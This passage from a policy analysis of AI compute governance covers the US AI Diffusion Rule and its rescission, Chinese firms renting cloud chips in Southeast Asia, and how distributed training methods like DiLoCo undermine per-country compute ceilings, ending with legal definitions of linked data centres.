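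The same approach did not resolve the bureau's other worry, that Chinese companies would use chips in third countries without importing them. The bureau partly addressed this by placing conditions on use. An approved company could not train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP for a customer headquartered outside the top tier, but it could still rent out chips for inference. This gap is part of the wider problem of renting chips across borders.

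### The objections

The chip makers' main complaint was lost markets. Nvidia and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. CSIS, using data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia's data centre capacity had been on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have placed more than 7 per cent of its total computing capacity in one country.

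Some of that demand would have moved instead of disappearing. CSIS named Australia, a top-tier country with about 3,000 megawatts planned, as the likely beneficiary of projects that could not go ahead in Southeast Asia. In that case, Nvidia would have sold many of the same chips for use in Australia, and Malaysia would have lost the investment. The ratios also matched the existing distribution of capacity fairly closely. On SemiAnalysis's figures, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the top tier as a whole had more than three-quarters. The rule would therefore have restricted future growth in particular countries more than it disrupted what the industry had already built, although a company with unusual plans, such as Oracle, could still have found it very restrictive.

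Critics also said that the rule favoured the largest cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its analysis. Because the limits were percentages, a company with 5,000,000 H100-equivalents could put 350,000 in one middle-tier country, while a company with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there. Local companies found it even harder to qualify, because the supplement made national authorisation depend on an arrangement between their government and the US government. A Malaysian firm could therefore meet every security standard and still be refused for diplomatic reasons. CSIS expected owners of half-finished data centres, with loans to repay, to lease them to an approved American company rather than wait.

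The Carnegie commentary does not really deny this advantage. It says that officials wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers, to limit the risk that chips would be diverted to China or used remotely from there, and that national authorisation would let trusted local companies do the same job. This is a convincing account of the government's intention, but it is less comforting to a small competitor. The suggestion that Microsoft had captured the process also fits poorly with Microsoft's later criticism of the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI.

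Smith's remark relates to the most divisive argument, which was about China. Critics said that middle-tier countries would buy Chinese chips if Washington rationed American ones. Officials answered that China had none to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for use at home. SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS support the officials' answer for the short term: a projected 1.8 million Huawei chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million American-held chips, which are more powerful, in the United States alone.

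CSIS accepted that reply for the next few years but doubted it would hold after that. It worried that India, the Gulf states and others would gradually turn to alternatives, paying for second-rate ones or building on freely available Chinese models, to avoid depending on Washington's goodwill. Stronger restrictions would make those alternatives more valuable. CSIS's view seems the better argument, since the shortage of Chinese chips was a fact about 2025, while the caps were supposed to run to 2027 and probably beyond. How quickly countries would have turned to alternatives is guesswork.

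CSIS also objected that the country cap would shrink as chips improved, calculating that 50,000 H100s amounted to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s. The smaller number of newer chips can do the same amount of computing, so this comparison is misleading, but the country's capacity would shrink relative to everyone else's. The bureau's own figures support this. It expected the leading clusters to grow so quickly that it more than tripled the allocation for a nationally authorised company between the end of 2025 and 2027, yet it left the country cap at 790 million TPP throughout. The cap for a whole country would have fallen from half of one authorised company's allocation to less than a sixth. CSIS suggested revising the thresholds every year. The bureau had promised annual reviews, but only of the allocations for the years after 2027.

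Governments resented being ranked below other countries more than they resented the size of the caps. The European Commission said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and argued that members of the European Union should be able to buy American chips without limits. Carnegie responded that most countries would never notice the cap, because few had the ambition or ability to build very large AI data centres. CSIS objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that forbidding a country to try is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

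### A rule that nobody had to obey

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep the rule and expand it. Instead, on 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. The bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

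That took another eighteen months, and the company ratios were still in the published regulations in August 2026. In the meantime, the Commerce Department drafted and then withdrew a successor with special treatment for any organisation that put 200,000 or more GB300s in one country, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule rescinding the old one. It was to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It rescinds both the country tiers and the programme for approved companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule limits users more than places, since it mainly restricts what companies from China and other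 embargoed countries can rent abroad. In it, the bureau also admits that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

There is therefore no record of how companies behave under limits of this kind. Nobody knows whether Oracle would have cut its plans in Malaysia or built more in the United States to get under the 7 per cent limit. Nor does anyone know how many governments would have signed agreements to double their caps, or whether the half-yearly chip accounts would have been accurate. Companies had four months to prepare for the rule, but they knew that a new administration might abolish it, so their decisions in that period would be poor evidence.

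The rule's abandonment is weak evidence against ceilings by place, too. The Trump administration dropped it before it had produced any results, in response to complaints from industry and foreign governments about limits that one country had imposed on the rest. Governments that had negotiated their own ceilings, as the CFE parties did, might have complained less, or might never have reached agreement. They would also have found it harder to count chips. The American caps applied only to chips within reach of US export law, whereas a treaty that included China would have to cover chips that Chinese companies designed and made at home.

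## Renting computing capacity across borders

The country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule counted installed chips, but a developer can use chips in a country where it owns nothing by renting them.

### From contract to finished model

Several companies can be involved in renting out one chip. One owns the building and leases space, power and cooling to a cloud provider, which is called co-location. The provider's customer, or tenant, pays to use a set number of chips for a set period. These contracts can be long. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or about 34,500 H100-equivalents.

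How much of the system a customer controls depends on what it rents. With "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets the machines and installs its own software. On a managed platform, the provider runs the software that schedules the work, and the customer supplies the data and the model design. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS's comment on a US bill, recommends that the bill cover both kinds of rental, because a customer can train a model on either.

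A tenant can train a model in another country without moving any chips. Its engineers send their data and code across the border to the data centre, where the chips do the calculations and exchange results. The engineers follow the run from their own country and can change or stop it. At the end they copy back the trained weights, the internal numbers that make up the finished model, and the provider can give the chips to another customer.

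The finished model is usually much smaller than the data. A model with one trillion weights, each stored with 16 bits, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

A thousand terabytes of training data would take about 93 days to send over the same connection. This explains why four Chinese engineers carried their data by plane in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes how they flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives. They planned to fly home with the trained model, so no restricted chips would cross the border in either direction.

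Many of the best-known American developers also rent their computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. These developers normally use chips that other companies own.

### Which work tolerates distance

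A tenant can train a model on chips on another continent almost as easily as on chips in the next room, because the heavy data traffic is between the chips. Spreading one training run over several distant data centres is harder. Batch work, such as processing a large archive overnight, is even less sensitive to delay than training.

Most inference can also run far from its users. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from the southern tip of Malaysia, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 45 milliseconds. Real connections are slower, but the delay is still small compared with the several seconds a chatbot often needs to write an answer. Tan considers cloud access more than sufficient for training frontier models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work, but says that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions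 still require physical access to chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, doubted that Chinese companies could use their rented capacity for large-scale training, because of the network delay between China and the data centres. A reader replied that this delay should not matter much, and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to have been right, since by November ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* was counting rented clusters as capacity for training the most advanced models.

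Companies still had to adapt models for Chinese customers inside China because privacy law bars personal data from leaving the country, according to people in the industry cited in ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. Chinese companies were also using more domestic chips for inference, while most still preferred Nvidia's for training.

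### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centres

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Citing Nikkei Asia, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have since rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers. These arrangements were generally legal until a US rule of November 2026 restricted large rentals abroad.

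The best-known companies renting capacity abroad are Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that both train their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, on chips that non-Chinese companies own and run. The newspaper's sources described a steady shift abroad from April 2025, when the US tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China.

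The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre for financial and scientific AI. Tan considers this enough to adjust an advanced model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one, which may be true of the very largest models. But if the chips were B200s, even this modest rental was equivalent to about 5,300 H100s. In 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

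DeepSeek was an exception in the Financial Times report because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained in China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, finds that three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94 per cent of the overseas computing capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The links to these tenants are partly inferred, and the data cover only the sites that Epoch AI tracks.

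Chinese companies have also tried to own chips abroad. According to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives that ChinaTalk cites, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without action.

Renting is different from diversion, in which someone illegally sends the chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and that it is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls. According to ChinaTalk, the US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed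 a criminal investigation, but the diversion remains an allegation. A count of chips by location correctly includes rented chips in the host's total, but it could also include diverted chips that have already left the country.

### How much capacity China rents

In the most widely quoted estimate, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the numbers behind these shares. The institute added together Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign clouds. Neither ServerNews nor Singh gives a margin of error. The 2027 forecast also predates the November rule, so it describes what might have happened if renting had continued freely.

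The table compares this with other estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Rented | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22 per cent |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32 per cent |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 (range 0.6 to 1.8) | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 4.8) | 37 per cent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 | not stated | about 20 per cent |

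For its April estimate, ChinaTalk used press reports and tender documents to assign a range of possible sizes to each known project, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then ran a simulation that repeatedly picked values from these ranges to produce a median and a spread. The newsletter called remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" in its calculation. It had asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say.

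King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated lower and upper bounds on the US computing capacity that Chinese companies rent. King added up rentals reported in the press to get a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that are not cloud providers, and capacity set aside for leading American developers. This left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. King thought the true figure was probably near the lower bound if the press reports were accurate, but stressed that nobody knows.

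The estimates of rented capacity are closer together than the shares, because the analysts disagree more about how much capacity China has at home. Smuggling is one reason for that disagreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the capacity smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The agreement on about a million rented is weaker confirmation than it looks, since King and ChinaTalk both relied heavily on press reports and would both miss a deal that no journalist found. For 2026, the evidence supports only an estimate of about a million, possibly much more.

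### What a territorial ceiling misses

A territorial ceiling counts the chips in a country, regardless of who uses them. According to Institute for Progress figures, China had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at home in 2026 and rented another million abroad. Under a ceiling of 3.6 million, inspectors would have found China exactly at its limit while it was using 28 per cent more. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 6 million at home and 2.8 million abroad, which would put China's use 47 per cent above its domestic stock. Malaysia's count would overstate its use, because it would include many chips that Malaysians do not use.

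Ceilings on every country would still limit the world's total, but one country could use much more than its own ceiling by renting from others. Suppose the world has ten countries, each with a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of at most one million. If one country fills its own ceiling and rents 50,000 from each of the other nine, it uses 550,000, more than half of the world's capacity, without any country exceeding its ceiling.

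Renting can also speed up training at home, even if the tenant never trains anything on the rented chips. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents might use 60,000 to answer users' requests (inference) and 40,000 to train models. If it moved the inference to rented chips abroad, it could use all 100,000 at home for training, two and a half times as many as before. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, warned the US Commerce Department that Chinese companies might free up domestic chips in this way. Data rules would prevent some of this for services that handle Chinese users' personal information, but Alibaba and ByteDance also serve foreign customers from Southeast Asia. A treaty that banned only rented training, as the Diffusion Rule partly did, would still allow countries to rent chips for inference and free up their own for training.

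### A tenant can lose access

A territorial ceiling still limits what a country could rely on in a crisis, because a foreign provider can cut off a customer. Heim and Egan point out that the provider can do this at any point, whereas an exporter cannot stop the use of a chip it has already shipped.

The tenant also has less control in ordinary times. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that tenants may have to share capacity and that new chips become available on the operator's timetable.

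Events in November 2026 showed that access to rented chips can be cut off quickly. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Akshita Singh, citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that after the new US rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told smaller cloud providers to exclude Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. Tencent could not have lost the 100,000 chips this way if they had been in its own buildings.

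But a provider can't take back a finished model. Once the tenant has copied the weights, it can use them on whatever chips it has, so a cut-off has to come before the training run ends. The November rule gave existing providers 90 days to obtain licences. In that time, a tenant with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete the training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the earlier example.

Someone also has to be willing to cut the tenant off, and the provider may have strong reasons not to. ChinaTalk reports that one operator in Johor gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single technology company, probably ByteDance in ChinaTalk's view. Governments also have reasons to hesitate. Tan argues that Washington can use a cut-off only once, because it would encourage China to make more of its own chips, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. A threat to end access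 is therefore credible mainly when the provider's government has authority over the provider and is prepared to accept the consequences.

### What providers can see and stop

Cloud providers already measure how much each customer uses, because they bill for it. Heim and Egan argue that these records are enough to identify the largest users without looking at their data, and that a provider could limit or suspend them. Usage records are less helpful for judging what a customer is doing. A customer with 50,000 chips running for three months may be training a model or serving a popular one, and the bill could be the same. Tan writes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical ability to do so. A provider of bare-metal machines would normally see less than one that runs a managed platform, because the customer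 controls more of the software.

The provider also has to know who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require identity checks modelled on those in banking. The version they recommended to the Commerce Department would apply the checks only above a high threshold of computing use, initially a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so that ordinary customers would notice little. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that any restriction on Chinese access would depend heavily on the quality of such checks. It also cautioned that a restriction would leave the United States able to see less of Chinese AI development, which is an argument for monitoring customers before excluding them.

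Tenants can evade the checks in fairly simple ways. Tan describes shell companies that hide the real owner and private networks that disguise where a user is connecting from. A customer can also stay below the threshold at each of several providers, as bank customers sometimes split deposits to avoid a report. If the threshold is 20,000 chips, a company could rent 15,000 from each of four providers and have 60,000 without giving any of them a reason to report it. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their customers who are close to the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on more than one list. This would catch the company if it used the same name each time and all four providers took part.

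## Sites linked by network

Using several distant data centres, or linked sites, for one training run is harder than renting a single one, because the chips must constantly exchange results over long distances. To the extent that developers can use linked sites this way, a ceiling on each country no longer limits the largest run that one project can complete.

### Why distance slows training

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the weights. The simplest way to divide this work among sites is data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Before starting the next step, the sites average their updates so that all the copies stay identical. A site that finishes early has to wait for the others.

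Connections inside a data centre are much faster than a typical business internet connection. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has external ports that can carry 28.8 terabits a second. That is 2,880 times the capacity of a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second.

A simple estimate shows how much this matters:

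transfer time = data volume ÷ link speed.

For the earlier example of a model with one trillion 16-bit weights, the updates come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which take 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the sites exchange updates after every step, a step lasts 26 seconds and the run takes 2.6 times as long. If they exchange updates only after every 100 steps, each exchange adds 16 seconds to 1,000 seconds of computing, or 1.6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for slower links.

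| Link speed | Transfer time | Extra time, exchange after every step | Extra time, exchange after every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 160 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 1,600 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 5 gigabits a second | 53 minutes | 32,000 per cent | 320 per cent |

The estimate omits several factors. The signal's travel time adds 24 milliseconds over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The amount of data on each link depends on how the sites exchange updates. If they form a ring and each passes pieces to its neighbours, each link carries data roughly equal to the model's size in each direction, however many sites there are. Breakdowns and slow sites add waiting time. Sites can save time by sending some updates while still computing others, and by compressing updates to use fewer bits per number.

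The 1.6 per cent in the table covers only the time spent on the network. Its most important omission is the effect on learning. When sites exchange updates rarely, their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

### Fast links between a company's own sites

A company with enough money can keep exchanging updates after every step by building faster links. Epoch AI worked out a hypothetical training run of this kind, with 10 gigawatts of chips divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion weights, far more than any model whose details developers have published.

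Each step would take about 5 seconds of computing. The updates come to about 1.15 million gigabits, so with links of 6 million gigabits a second, the sites could exchange them in about 220 milliseconds, including the signal delay. Even if the sites stopped computing during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres. The chips would cost far more than the buildings.

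The design links sites over land within one country, and linking them across an ocean would be harder. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 terabits a second, so even if a developer had the whole cable, each exchange for the 72-trillion-weight model would take nearly 6 seconds, longer than the computing takes. An exchange for a one-trillion-weight model would take only 0.08 seconds plus the signal delay, so the difficulty would be getting that much capacity on a cable that other customers also use.

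Companies have already trained models across several sites, though they have published few details. Epoch AI writes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and that in May 2025 Nvidia tested split training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, using a model with 340 billion weights. In its work on the power demands of training, Epoch AI also says that Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis thinks Google could connect its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model.

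Microsoft has described plans for a network of large AI data centres in different regions that can train models together. These plans and the examples above supersede an earlier suggestion by Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, that linked data centres would have to be relatively close together (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*).

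Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites and to spread a run across several mainly when no one location can supply enough electricity. More sites mean more links that can fail, more complicated software and permits from more authorities. A territorial ceiling would give companies a similar reason to spread runs across sites, because it too would limit what they could install in one place.

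### Exchanging updates less often

Other methods use slower links and exchange updates less often. In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method from Google DeepMind that most later work builds on. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far each weight has moved since the last exchange, and average the changes:

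average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites independently move it to 1.04, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.00. The average change is 0.03. DiLoCo combines this average with part of the changes from earlier exchanges, which improves the result, rather than simply setting the weight to 1.03. All four sites then continue from the new value. With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a standard collection of text while communicating 500 times less.

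Later versions reduce the load on the network further. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one that sends the model in pieces while training continues and uses 4 bits instead of the usual 32 for each number in the updates. Together, these changes cut the required link speed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

Small companies have used such methods to train models over the internet. Prime Intellect, for example, trained the 10-billion-weight model INTELLECT-1 on computers that various contributors provided. The computers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so communication added about 18 per cent to the computing time. The run used 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the end of 2025 the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing that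 Epoch AI estimated for the largest models.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more advanced method, which divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back a combined version. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns. The groups can also use different generations of chips.

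Google used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, says the regions were linked at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

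These link speeds would be too slow for some models. Sending a full copy of the 12-billion-weight model at those speeds takes 38 to 96 seconds. Sending a trillion weights at 5 gigabits a second takes 53 minutes, as in the table above, so the developer of a model that size would need faster links, heavier compression or longer gaps between exchanges.

Some training work needs less communication still. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and developers train it on the attempts that score well. The chips that generate the attempts send back mostly text. They need a recent copy of the model, but it can be several training steps out of date. To train INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines, and generating them used four times as much computing as the training itself. As developers put more of their computing into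 reinforcement learning, a larger share of each project becomes easy to spread across countries.

### How much efficiency is lost

The table brings together the runs for which Epoch AI or Google gives figures.

| Run or design | Weights | Sites | Distance | Reported cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | 340 billion | 2 | 1,000 km | not published |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | many contributors on the internet | not published | 7 minutes of exchange per 38 of computing |
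| Google's run, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | not published | not published for this run |
| Epoch AI's design, not built | 72 trillion | 23 | network of 4,800 km | up to 5 per cent more time |

In Google's tests of the same method, models scored an average of 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventionally trained ones. The scores were close at every size tested, up to 9 billion weights. Epoch AI gives a less favourable figure for the original DiLoCo, based on earlier measurements by Charles and colleagues: going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as one at a single site.

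These findings may be compatible. A model trained with a third less computing can score almost as high, and Google's researchers attribute the small differences in their results to ordinary variation between runs. They also changed how the groups combine their updates, which may have reduced the loss.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the method works as well for the largest training runs. One of Google's main comparisons used a model with 5 billion weights, trained on one trillion words or parts of words. INTELLECT-1 had twice as many weights and used the same amount of text, so Google's model would have taken about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but they have not published a test near the size of the most advanced models.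 For runs that large, the case for fast links between a few sites is stronger, because the training itself is unchanged and the developer mainly has to build the network.

### What this does to a regional ceiling

Suppose eight countries each have a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one developer fills all eight. No country exceeds its limit. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the developer links the eight sites and loses as much efficiency as Epoch AI's figure for eight groups suggests, the combined capacity is worth:

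800,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 533,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

In the same 90 days, the developer could train a model equivalent to one trained at a single site with about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times what the ceiling would allow in any one country. With dedicated fibre and Epoch AI's 5 per cent delay, the single-site equivalent would be nearly eight times that limit.

A country can already use more capacity than its own ceiling permits by renting sites elsewhere. If those sites could not work together, the ceilings would still limit the size of each training run. Network links remove much of that protection by letting several sites share a run. A treaty that aims to limit the largest run therefore needs to cap the run itself or the total capacity available to one project.

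A host government can disconnect the site on its territory, but this may not stop the training run. In ordinary synchronous training, losing one site interrupts all the others until the operator rearranges the work. Google designed its newer method to continue when a group of chips drops out. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the method with eight groups spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. The researchers were addressing hardware failures, but the same design would make a run less dependent on any one host country.

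Some specialists think the effect on policy is smaller than it appears. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that governments could still keep track of computing capacity, because only around a dozen companies own the data centres, even if there are more buildings. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will assemble enough chips over the internet to compete with the most advanced models this decade. Both arguments are fairly reassuring about tracking owners but not about country ceilings, since a large company may already have tens of thousands of chips in each of several countries.

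Companies' current preference for large sites is also weak evidence of what would happen under a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that a party breaking a ban on large runs would probably try to hide the work, perhaps by dividing it among many sites. They therefore think inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, and they recommend tracking the chips more than the buildings.

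### Two legal tests of when sites count as one

A treaty that tried to take linked sites into account would have to define them. Two recent texts do so, for different purposes.

The first is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same "networked cluster" if they meet any one of three conditions:

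- they are in the same physical location;
- the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The second is the US rule of November 2026 on remote access. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in China and certain other countries. Officials add up the capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten gives the same list with "or" in place of "and", so sites would need only one of the three features rather than all of them.

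| | Draft agreement, 2025 | US rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the count decides | which chips need monitoring | whether a supplier needs a licence |
| Threshold | 16 H100-equivalents | about 760 H100-equivalents |
| What counts | all chips in the cluster | capacity provided to the restricted companies |
| Basis for linking sites | location, link speed or joint work | how the facilities operate together |

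#### The draft agreement's test

The draft sets the figure at 25 gigabits a second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary owners would not reach it by accident, but low enough to make training across several small unmonitored groups difficult. It also limits the chips' total memory, partly to prevent distributed training. A site that uses data parallelism needs enough memory for a full copy of the model.

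The first two conditions can be too broad. Three eight-H100 servers in the same building form one cluster, even if they have different owners and never share work. A single rack of recent Nvidia chips has external ports with more than a thousand times the bandwidth threshold, so a strict reading might join large data centres merely because they have good connections. This does little harm in the draft, because those data centres would need monitoring anyway. But if negotiators used the same test to calculate a country's or project's capacity, it could join unrelated sites.

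The bandwidth condition can also miss sites that work together. Google trained one model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, well below the threshold. The third condition would still cover those regions, because they were performing a workload together. But to apply it, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, while they can check a building's location and connection speeds from the equipment. As methods that need less communication improve, the draft's test will depend more on the third condition. The draft anticipates revisions to the definition and would let the treaty's technical body propose them.

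#### The American test

The American definition starts from how the operator runs its facilities. It could treat too many sites as linked, because cloud companies routinely balance work among their data centres and copy data between them, for example to keep a service running during a power failure. Suppose a restricted company rents 500 H100-equivalents in Japan and 500 in Germany from the same provider, for two unrelated products. If the sites count as linked, the company has 1,000 and is over the threshold; otherwise it is under the threshold at both. On Katten's wording, copying data between the sites as part of a unified system might be enough to link them.

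As Morrison Foerster words it, the test might leave out some sites that train together. In a run like Google's, each site works independently most of the time and sends occasional updates. The sites clearly share a task, but it is less clear that they balance workloads, or that exchanging parts of a model counts as replicating data. Morrison Foerster says how sites are added up is a key subject for industry comments, which the bureau is accepting until 19 January 2027.

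#### Counting a linked system by country

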